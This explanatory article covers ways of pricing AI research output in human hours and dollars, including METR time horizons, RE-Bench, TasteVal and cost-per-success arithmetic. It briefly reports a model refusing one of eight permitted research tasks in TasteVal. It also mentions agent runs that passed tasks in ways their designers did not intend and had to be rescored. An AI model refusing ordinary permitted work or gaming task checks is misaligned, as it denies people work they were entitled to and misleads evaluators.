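# Measuring AI research capability in human labor and cost equivalents

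## What it means to price research in hours or dollars

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prove theorems, predict the shapes of proteins and find faster ways to train other AI systems. These results share no natural scale. One common way to measure an achievement, and by extension the capability of the system behind it, is to estimate how much human work the same result would have required, either in dollars or in hours, specifying whose time is counted. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but "cost" has several meanings, which can produce very different estimates for research.

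### One proof, four prices

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a fluid obeying them can start at rest and, under a smooth force, reach unbounded speed in a finite time. The proof settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that work through many steps on their own, here with the ability to read web pages and run code) reached the proof about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. There are at least four ways to price this result.

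One is the cost of the run, which OpenAI executives put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Outsiders can do a rough check. The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments that vendors charge for) while resolving Navier–Stokes. These would cost $6.5 million at OpenAI's public price of $50 per million for GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof. The whole effort, including other problems that the agents tried, used about 300 billion tokens, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) priced at $15 million on the same basis.

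Another measure is the replacement cost, which is what it would cost to get the same result from people, including pay, overhead and experiments. No mathematician could have quoted a fee for the Navier–Stokes proof. The nearest evidence is the work of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company, who spent almost a year on closely related questions and solved one about fluids without viscosity. If each earned $300,000 a year, their work would have cost roughly $600,000 in salaries. But that estimate is for a different theorem, and the two men made heavy use of AI tools. The Navier–Stokes question had been open for about 90 years, and there is no human solution on record whose cost could be estimated.

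Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that each of the problems carries a $1 million prize, which is the closest thing to a price posted by a buyer. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. The company evidently spent more than that and presented the result as evidence of how fast its systems are improving, so it was probably paying for a demonstration at least as much as for a theorem.

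The proof's value to society is even harder to estimate. As TechSpot points out, the proof concerns the limits of the equations as a mathematical system and does not predict that water or air will do anything strange. Its value therefore lies mostly in any later mathematics and physics that come out of it, which could be worth far less or far more than the computing cost.

Software shows how wide the gap between production cost and value can get. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School, in an abstract that Willison (2025) quotes, valued widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion on the supply side and $8.8 trillion on the demand side. According to The Decoder, the smaller figure is the cost of rewriting all the packages once, and the larger figure, more than 2,000 times as high, is the cost if every company that uses them had to write its own. The cost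 of producing a theorem or a training method is also a poor guide to its value, since one copy serves everyone.

Public claims often treat one of these prices as if it were another. For example, VentureBeat relayed DeepMind's estimate that finding one protein structure by experiment costs $100,000 on average, and the claim that the 200 million predictions from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, had potentially saved "trillions of dollars". At that average, the replacement cost of the predictions is $20 trillion. But that money is saved only if someone would otherwise have spent it, and no funder was going to pay for 200 million experimental structures. The predictions are also not the same product as experimental measurements.

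In August 2026, the cost of a computer run was reported as the cost of research. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find solutions to ten long-open problems at roughly $2,000 in total, at the public rates for its model Sol. A Forbes report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*, called this "the cost of producing new results". But the $2,000 does not cover the time people spent on the manuscripts and on the formal, computer-checkable versions of the proofs. Willison (2026) took the figure to be the price of each problem, and remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent such sums on without a solution.

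### Human-time equivalent

The human-time equivalent of a result is the number of hours a stated kind of person would need to produce the same result. The number means very little without a statement of the kind of person and the working conditions.

An estimate in hours or dollars depends on whose time is counted. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimates how long its tasks take a human expert. A novice might need ten times as long, or might never finish, which would make the equivalent infinite. At the research frontier, only a handful of specialists may be able to do the work, and their hours are not interchangeable with those of an average professional. When the number of results is large, loose assumptions about the worker can change the total greatly. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, wrote that experiments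 would need "hundreds of millions of years" to match the system's predictions, which fits their remark that a structure often took a year or more. In a University of Cambridge profile, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has also spoken of "a billion years of PhD time", which instead fits an assumption of one whole doctorate per structure.

How long a research task takes depends as much on prior context as on skill. METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One said that his first record took about 70 hours, most of it spent learning the code and the submission process, and that his most recent took about ten minutes. He did not think the ten minutes was typical, but the gap shows that a newcomer's hours include learning time that a veteran no longer needs.

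The number of hours a result is worth also depends on the expert's tools. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, records two reference times for professional tasks, one for an expert working without AI and one for an expert using it. The study uses the unaided time as its main yardstick because that time does not depend on which model the expert used. This choice is sensible, but unaided experts are becoming a somewhat artificial comparison. If the yardstick is an expert with current tools, the human-time equivalent of a fixed result shrinks every time the tools improve.

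Failed attempts may be the largest item. Both speedrun contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. One record took about 20 hours of searching before any sign of success, and another involved about 20 hours of dead ends. They estimated an average of 24 hours per record across six records. One of them also estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and conversation not tied to any particular record. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours per record, enough to double the average. METR excluded this time, as well as the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, and says that such omissions probably make its estimate of human effort too low.

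Comparing hours also requires that the results be the same. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each use AI to draft a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft without checking it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves more time, but that brief still contains two errors for somebody else to find. Lijo recommends comparing whole workflows, each run until someone uses the output, and reporting the errors that get through alongside the time saved.

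An AI agent's running time doesn't measure how long a person would take to do the same work. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, whatever it produced. An agent that spends eight hours on a job a person could do in ten minutes still logs a full workday, so the figure does not necessarily represent the work of three additional researchers, although it can sound that way, as Jungco (2026) observed in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

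### From hours to dollars

The simplest conversion multiplies hours by a wage, and the result depends heavily on which wage is used. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI built to test its models, used the median hourly wage in each occupation. For the 220 tasks they released publicly, the average was 404 minutes and $361, or about $54 an hour. They note that this probably understates the market price of their experts, who had 14 years of experience on average. METR used $150 an hour for the speedrun, to match a $300,000 salary for a junior AI researcher. Forty hours of work costs about $2,100 at the GDPval average and $6,000 at METR's rate.

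A wage also leaves out benefits, management and office space, and METR's $150 hourly rate is just the salary divided by about 2,000 working hours. AI research has the added cost of experiments, because testing an idea means renting or tying up expensive chips. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and METR left that out of the human cost. When METR set AI agents to the same problem, experiments made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so comparing salaries with token bills would have missed most of the spending.

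For this reason METR prefers to compare total spending, and it warns that converting dollars back into hours becomes awkward when experiments take a large share of the spending. If an agent spends $10,000, including $8,000 on chip rental, the total equals 67 hours of human labor at $150 an hour, but 53 of those hours represent hardware that a human researcher might have needed too.

The main choice in pricing AI use is between list price, which outside customers pay, and supply cost, which the developer pays to provide the same computation. OpenAI reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026 "at API prices", the published rates for customers who connect their own software to its models. Fortune (2026) described the same sum as "computing costs", but the published rates do not show what OpenAI pays internally, as the newsletter The Rundown AI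 pointed out. The list price is the cost to a university that buys access, while the relevant number for the developer depends on how else it could use its chips. It is the supply cost if the chips would otherwise be idle, and something nearer the list price if they could have served paying customers.

Estimates based on list prices also depend on which rate is used. The 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's standard rate, $9.75 million at its rate for long inputs, and $1.3 million at the rate for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. All three sums leave out the text that the agents read, for which OpenAI charges separately. The model that did the work was not on sale, so nobody could have bought this run at any of these prices.

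### Cost per success

AI systems often fail, and somebody has to find out when they have. The figure to set against a human's cost is therefore the cost per success: total spending on all attempts, failed ones included, plus checking, divided by the number of valid results. For repeated attempts at one kind of task this becomes

cost per success = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

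If each try costs the same and succeeds independently with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* tries on average, so its expected cost is the cost of one try divided by *p*. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines its measure this way, without a term for checking. That suits test questions with known answers, but research results have no answer key and need to be checked.

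In a hypothetical example, a task takes an expert 40 hours at $150 an hour, or $6,000. One attempt by an agent costs $300, and checking the output takes two hours of the expert's time, which costs another $300.

| Success rate | Average attempts | Agent runs alone | Runs plus checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $600 | $1,200 |
| 25% | 4 | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| 10% | 10 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| 5% | 20 | $6,000 | $12,000 |

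At a 25% success rate, the AI route costs $2,400 per valid result, compared with $6,000 for the expert. At 10%, the two routes cost the same, and the expert still spends 20 hours per valid result reading mostly wrong answers. Leaving out the cost of checking would put the break-even success rate at 5%. Even if the agent were free, checking would cost $3,000 per valid result at a 10% success rate.

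The GDPval figures show the same pattern, though they come from 2025 models and from office work instead of research. GPT-5's output cost less than a dollar per task, compared with $361 for the expert's, a 474-fold difference. But expert review cost $86, and graders preferred the model's work to the human's only 39% of the time. If the model retries until its work is accepted, each accepted result costs about $222, and its advantage falls to 1.63-fold. Even if every output had passed, the model would have been only about four times cheaper, because someone would still have had to review each one.

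The formula is less reliable for open problems. Attempts are not independent, so if an agent has failed at a conjecture fifty times, its next attempt probably has a lower chance of success than its average success rate. Checking can also miss errors. The comparison usually leaves out human failures too, since Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert is nearly always right, which is reasonable for test questions but plainly wrong for research. If the expert in the example succeeded only half the time, the human cost per success would be $12,000, and the agent would break even at a 5% success rate.

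### Why a common unit is useful

One reason to price research in hours or dollars is to compare unlike results, such as a new theorem and a 1% faster training run, since people could in principle have worked on both. Another is to help a laboratory with a fixed budget choose between hiring researchers and buying computation. METR argues that spending is the right measure because it is what such a laboratory is deciding about, and its expenditure horizon is meant to show the budget beyond which people become the better buy. Governments and outside researchers also want early warning, because if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could speed up inside companies before outsiders notice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes a July 2025 workshop of researchers, policy experts and forecasters, calls this a potential source of "major strategic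 surprise" and judges the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient to track it. The report recommends better indicators but cautions that new data may not settle the experts' disagreement, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

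## Timed comparisons between AI systems and human experts

The most direct way to find a human-time equivalent is to give people and AI systems the same task and record how long the people take. Experimenters can compare the results after a fixed working time, or the time taken to reach a fixed result. Either way, the tasks have to be small enough to make hiring experts affordable, and clear enough for a program to score the answers.

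### People and agents on the same clock

METR fixed the working time in *RE-Bench*, its 2024 benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of seven machine-learning engineering problems. One task is to speed up a kernel, the low-level code that runs an operation on a graphics chip. Another is to train the small language model GPT-2 further so that it answers questions. Every participant, human or AI, started with an existing solution, one to six H100s (Nvidia chips widely used in AI research), and a way to check the score. For *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. About 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat a strong solution prepared by the designers.

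Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The experts' 32-hour score is the best result from four separate eight-hour attempts by different people, and the agents' totals also pooled separate runs. The longer budgets therefore compared the benefit of adding another expert with that of running the same agent again, rather than how either would do in a single 32-hour attempt.

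The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but the agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts did, and occasionally one was excellent. Both models produced kernels that outperformed those of all nine experts who tried that task.

The human advantage on longer budgets has since disappeared, at least on tasks of this general kind. In the TasteVal study of October 2026 (described below), a model outperformed the best human attempts, on average, across seven AI research problems, each with 40 hours of chip time and up to five days of elapsed time. METR still uses the RE-Bench tasks as part of a larger collection, for which it now fixes the result and compares the time taken to reach it.

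### From success rates to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defining it as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They combined RE-Bench, HCAST (another set of software tasks) and 66 shorter tasks of their own.

METR first times human professionals on each task. They work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years of experience on average, and are paid to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where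 METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task.

Next, METR runs the model six times on each task, with limits on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs that passed in a way the task's designers did not intend, and rescore them.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of task length takes up the same distance. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be rearranged as

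probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Suppose that two hypothetical models both have a time horizon of eight hours, but that success falls off more gradually for the second.

| Human time for the task | First model (β = 1) | Second model (β = 0.5) |
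|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 33% |

The two models have the same time horizon at the usual 50% success standard, but at 80% the first model's horizon is two hours and the second's is 30 minutes. Someone who needs dependable work would much prefer the first model, but the second might be preferable for very long tasks if failures are easy to discard.

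The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, whose time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also requires each task to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

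### Longer horizons, wider error bars

When Kwa and colleagues published their results, OpenAI's o3 was among the best models, with a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

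The interval is so wide mainly because METR had run short of hard tasks. Human contractors had finished most of the original tasks in eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even an enlarged set as "nearly saturated". Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, counted 19 software tasks with an estimated human time above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If a model rarely fails, there is little evidence of where its success rate drops to 50%, and a few tasks can move the estimate by many hours. Cotra added that the times for the longest tasks were more often guessed than measured. From May 2026, METR warned on its results page that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

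METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks estimated to take humans much longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

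An increase from 110 minutes to a 40-hour week is about 22-fold, or nearly four and a half doublings. That takes about 16 months at 3.6 months per doubling, but would have taken two and a half years at the original seven-month pace. So the acceleration is hard to dismiss even if "about a week" is off by a factor of two.

The models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reported that they produced nothing METR's staff considered useful when asked to design new evaluations of AI systems. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to measure is a routine part of AI research, so a time horizon of a week on checkable tasks does not mean that a model can do all the work a researcher does in a week.

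### Efficiency with experiments

Research capability can also be measured by the computing a model uses, rather than by hours of human work. Much of AI research consists of deciding which experiment to run next, and chips are often scarcer than people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore measures how much computing a model needs for its experiments to match an expert's result. The paper calls the skill involved experimental taste, the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

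The study separates research taste from programming skill by splitting the work in two. The person or model under test proposes experiments in words, and a separate AI agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The coding agent is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of use of a single H100 or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

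Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with recent experience at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand, and did not allow AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. The baseline for each task is the best attempt by any expert who attempted it.

A model has a compute multiplier of 2 if it needs 20 chip-hours to reach a score that takes the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, refused one of the eight tasks. On the other seven, its multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to reaching in about 17 chip-hours a score that took the expert 40. The model was probably better than the experts at these tasks, but how much better is quite uncertain, because the multipliers for individual tasks often differed by orders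 of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn say they trust the trend more than any one model's score.

The cost gap is much larger. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time and the fees for all the AI agents. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on the same basis, with salary at $119 an hour. If the expert used the full 40 chip-hours, at $2.50 each, the remaining $9,000 or so would pay for at most 76 hours of work, or about two working weeks.

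Even $9,123 understates the cost of the human baseline, because an average of three experts attempted each task and only the best attempt counted. Nobody could tell in advance who would do best, so getting that result cost closer to $27,000, almost a hundred times the cost of a model's run. On the other hand, Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each task, including a fast and reliable scoring method, which real research problems seldom have.

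The researchers tested how much access to the scoring method matters by withholding it on four of the tasks. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the model was at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the scoring method. Still, a drop of about half is roughly what one would expect if part of the model's advantage came from having a clear number to improve.

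The models' rate of improvement depends on the measure used. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that, and recent models reach a good solution much sooner than their predecessors did. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The compute multiplier matters more to a laboratory that is short of chips, while final quality matters more if the problem needs a better answer than anyone has found so far.

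In the transcripts, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which made real improvements harder to distinguish from chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Under these conditions, TasteVal compares skill at adapting known methods, and it doesn't measure skill at choosing which problem to work on.

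### Estimated human times

Hiring experts for two weeks per task is expensive, and for specialized research there may be very few to hire. Some studies therefore estimate how long experts would take instead of measuring it.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. It describes them as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends an existing result with known techniques. The answers are new and sometimes publishable, but not important discoveries. Each answer is a number or expression that a program can check and that is hard to guess. The organizers did not reject problems just because AI could solve them, so the set should be closer to ordinary calculations than one built to defeat the models.

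GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. By the study's estimate, a world expert without AI would need about a day or less for a typical problem. At the $150 an hour that METR uses for AI researchers, eight hours of work costs $1,200, about 400 times as much as the AI. But this comparison leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work, because the answers were known in advance. If a physicist who did not know them spent two hours checking each result, using the AI would cost a little over $300 per problem, about a quarter of the cost of the expert.

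The expert day is a rough estimate. For one problem, about black holes and entanglement, an author of the original paper took about a day to adapt its calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern agents, only a few other experts could have solved the problem, and they would have needed several days. Many contributors created problems by changing calculations they had already published. The contributor had old code and notes to work from, whereas the agent had to find the paper and reconstruct the method. Because the agent had more to do, one day may be too low an estimate of the human time equivalent to its work. The full set of 50 problems can't be measured in a single physicist's time, because Chandra and colleagues doubt that anyone could attempt more than a fraction of them.

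A more extreme shortcut is to have AI models estimate the human times. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. Its creator could not afford to hire people to do them, so he asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher, working without AI, would need to reach each of five scores on every task. Using those estimates, he found that the 50% time horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months.

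The figure for Opus 4.6 is about three times METR's estimate for the same model, though within METR's wide interval. The four models' time estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold. For three tasks, the creator made his own estimates before seeing theirs, and his were lower by a factor of about three for the easiest scores and eight for the hardest. Adjusting all the times to match his would lower the horizons by similar factors, bringing them close to METR's numbers, but would lengthen the doubling time only to 5.7 months. He thinks the agreement with METR is probably a coincidence, and three guesses by one person are a weak basis for an adjustment. The adjustment is more useful as a test of the method, because it shows how little the growth rate changes when the time estimates are badly wrong.

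Of these designs, TasteVal provides the strongest comparison with people because experts did the work under nearly the same conditions as the models. TheoPhysEval has reliable answers but only rough human times. WeirdML's success rates are measured, but its hours are model output, so it would be misleading to quote its 38 hours as time somebody worked.

### Does solving time measure difficulty?

All of these methods assume that tasks that take people longer are also, in some sense, harder for AI. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, that he did not think solving time was a great way to think about difficulty. He gave the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the best school students have about an hour and a half for each problem. Litt said many of these problems would take a professional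 mathematician longer. Contest problems draw on a narrow set of techniques that the students have practiced, while a professional is used to trying anything and would not feel the same pressure.

If an olympiad problem takes a trained student 90 minutes and a professor a day, it has at least two human-time equivalents, and the longer one comes from the more accomplished mathematician. Litt also said he knew of no other mathematician who could prove the theorems he was proving, because people approach the subject so differently. There may therefore be no typical expert to time on research problems.

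Litt was not much happier with the alternative, which is to judge a problem's difficulty from the finished proof. Once a model has produced a proof, people can easily conclude that the problem was easy all along. A time recorded beforehand at least prevents that. Elsewhere in the interview, Litt himself used time to describe difficulty. He said that the open problems AI had solved by then were roughly what a strong student could do in a couple of hours, and that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. He said this before the Navier–Stokes proof, but it shows that even a skeptic finds time useful for distinguishing small problems from large ones.

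A rough unit can still rank tasks and show a trend, which is the best reply to Litt. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every time horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested less uniform errors by rerunning METR's analysis with uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

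This test could not show whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows. METR would need to release more data on who did which task to settle the question.

Evidence also suggests that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve instead of METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and log time. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between two and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of rapid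 doubling could partly reflect models passing through the range where difficulty hardly increases. That would not explain the most recent growth, which is well above 30 minutes, but it makes comparisons between early and late doublings doubtful.

WeirdML's results show another inconsistency. When its creator fitted separate curves for low, medium and high scores, the same model had shorter time horizons at the higher scores. He suggested that some tasks take people a long time because they need a lot of routine code and others because they need a clever idea, and that AI has a much bigger advantage on the first kind. This explanation is plausible, though errors in the estimated human times could account for some of the pattern. It is close to Litt's complaint that hours of typing and hours of thought are counted as the same thing.

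### Context, scoring and budgets

METR bases its human completion times on people who are new to the task. It compares these people to new hires or freelance contractors, and says its estimates are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project. The estimates therefore make AI look more useful to an established team than it is, because the team would otherwise usually give the work to someone who has worked on the project for years.

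METR's averages also leave out failed human attempts. If three people try a task and only the fastest finishes, that person's time becomes the length of the task, even though someone picked at random from the three would probably have failed. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the time horizons by 28–47%. Leaving out failures makes human times too short. Missing context has the opposite effect, but nobody has shown that the two errors are similar in size, so they may not cancel out.

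The studies also differ in their rules on AI assistance: the RE-Bench experts could use language models, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not allow AI help with the parts of the job they were testing.

Pass/fail scoring discards most of the information about quality. A program that passes its automatic tests gets full credit, even if no colleague would accept the code. METR says that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, and that agents in its original study did worse on messier tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI says that benchmark tasks are well defined and self-contained, while tasks in real workplaces depend on other tasks and other people, and sometimes start with working out what needs doing.

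*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80%-success time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, which are based on tasks from the companies' own work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam projected the METR figures from a general capability index instead of measuring them directly, and because the companies define their tasks differently. More seriously, he found that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated one. If that continues, the usual defense of time horizons, that the trend is sound even if the level is not, will hold only for benchmark tasks.

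A time horizon also leaves out how much the AI system spent. METR caps the time and tokens for each run, but two models with the same horizon can cost very different amounts to run, and a higher cap might raise either one's score. Jaffe and Sherburn saw signs that spending more helps when they made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 for 53% more money, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes the possibility of no improvement. RE-Bench had already shown that changing the budget can reverse the ranking of people and agents, so a comparison that omits the budget can favor either side. METR's expenditure horizon tries to solve this problem by comparing people and agents at equal cost.

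## What budgets reveal when agents and people work on the same problem

METR finds an agent's expenditure horizon by plotting improvement against dollars spent, with one curve for people and one for the agent. The horizon is the budget at which the curves cross. The agent achieves more than people at budgets below the horizon and less at budgets above it. Spending should include wages, tokens and the chips used in experiments. METR published the method in July 2026 with a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest whose leading contributors it had interviewed. The method also gets more information from a run than pass/fail scoring does, because it uses the size of each improvement.

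### Why the curves cross

The curves cross only if the agent starts faster than people and then slows down more sharply, which is the pattern RE-Bench found in 2024. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain it by imagining a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheap and quick but cannot reach the upper branches. In their equation,

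share of apples left = λ·e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)·e^(−hH)

λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, *H* and *A* are the dollars spent on people and on the agent, and *h* and *a* are the rates at which those dollars find unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which either can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose an agent can reach 20% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do (*h* = 0.1 and *a* = 1 per $1,000).

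| Budget | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| $1,000 | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| $2,000 | 17.3% | 18.1% |
| $4,000 | 19.6% | 33.0% |
| $8,000 | 20.0% | 55.1% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $1,840. The example also shows why running a good agent twice doesn't double the gain. A second $2,000 spent on this agent adds only 2.3 percentage points, compared with almost 15 for people, because the first run has already found most of the easy improvements.

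For the same reason, the expenditure horizon depends on whether other agents have already worked on the problem. In this model, human work removes low and high apples in equal proportion, so it doesn't change the horizon, but an agent removes only the low ones. If another agent has already spent about $810 on the tree, the next one has no advantage over people even at the start, so its horizon is zero. In reality, human discoveries probably also create new low apples, which the model does not include.

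Cunningham and Shetty cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 of the changes helped, together cutting training time by roughly 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements when working by hand, but did not consider them ground-breaking research.

A laboratory that can divide its budget should switch from the agent to people well before the curves cross, when the next dollar would buy as much progress from people as from the agent. In the example, this point is also at about $810. By then the agent has picked 11% of the apples, which would have cost about $1,180 with people, so the laboratory is about $370 better off. METR calls this amount the cost saving. If the laboratory keeps using the agent until the curves cross, it saves nothing, since people could have achieved the same result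 for the same money. The cost saving is always smaller than the expenditure horizon, and comes close to it only if the agent makes nearly all its progress at once and then stops. METR regards the cost saving as the better guide to an agent's economic value, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

If the agent could reach every apple, it would be ahead at every budget, so the curves would never cross. METR says that if this happened across the main areas of frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. The agent's work would then have to be priced directly, for example in dollars per 1% improvement. METR's (2026) survey of capability measures also describes comparing what people and agents spend to reach the same score. In the example, people would spend ten times as much as the agent to reach any given score.

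The expenditure horizon becomes unreliable before it becomes undefined, because when the two curves are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves their crossing a long way. An agent whose returns fell only slightly faster than people's would be close to replacing them, but its expenditure horizon would be very hard to estimate.

### The human cost of a 1% speedup

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its error at predicting unseen text falls to a set level. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two through a series of 82 records. METR (2026) argued that a contest like this is suitable for comparing agents with people because its long history gives a rough sense of how much human effort the progress took. But nobody had logged the hours, so METR had to reconstruct them.

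The two contributors averaged 24 hours per record across six records, which added up to a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind every record from the code changes, discussions and timing logs. METR told it to allow for dead ends, which do not show in finished code. Its estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1% speedup.

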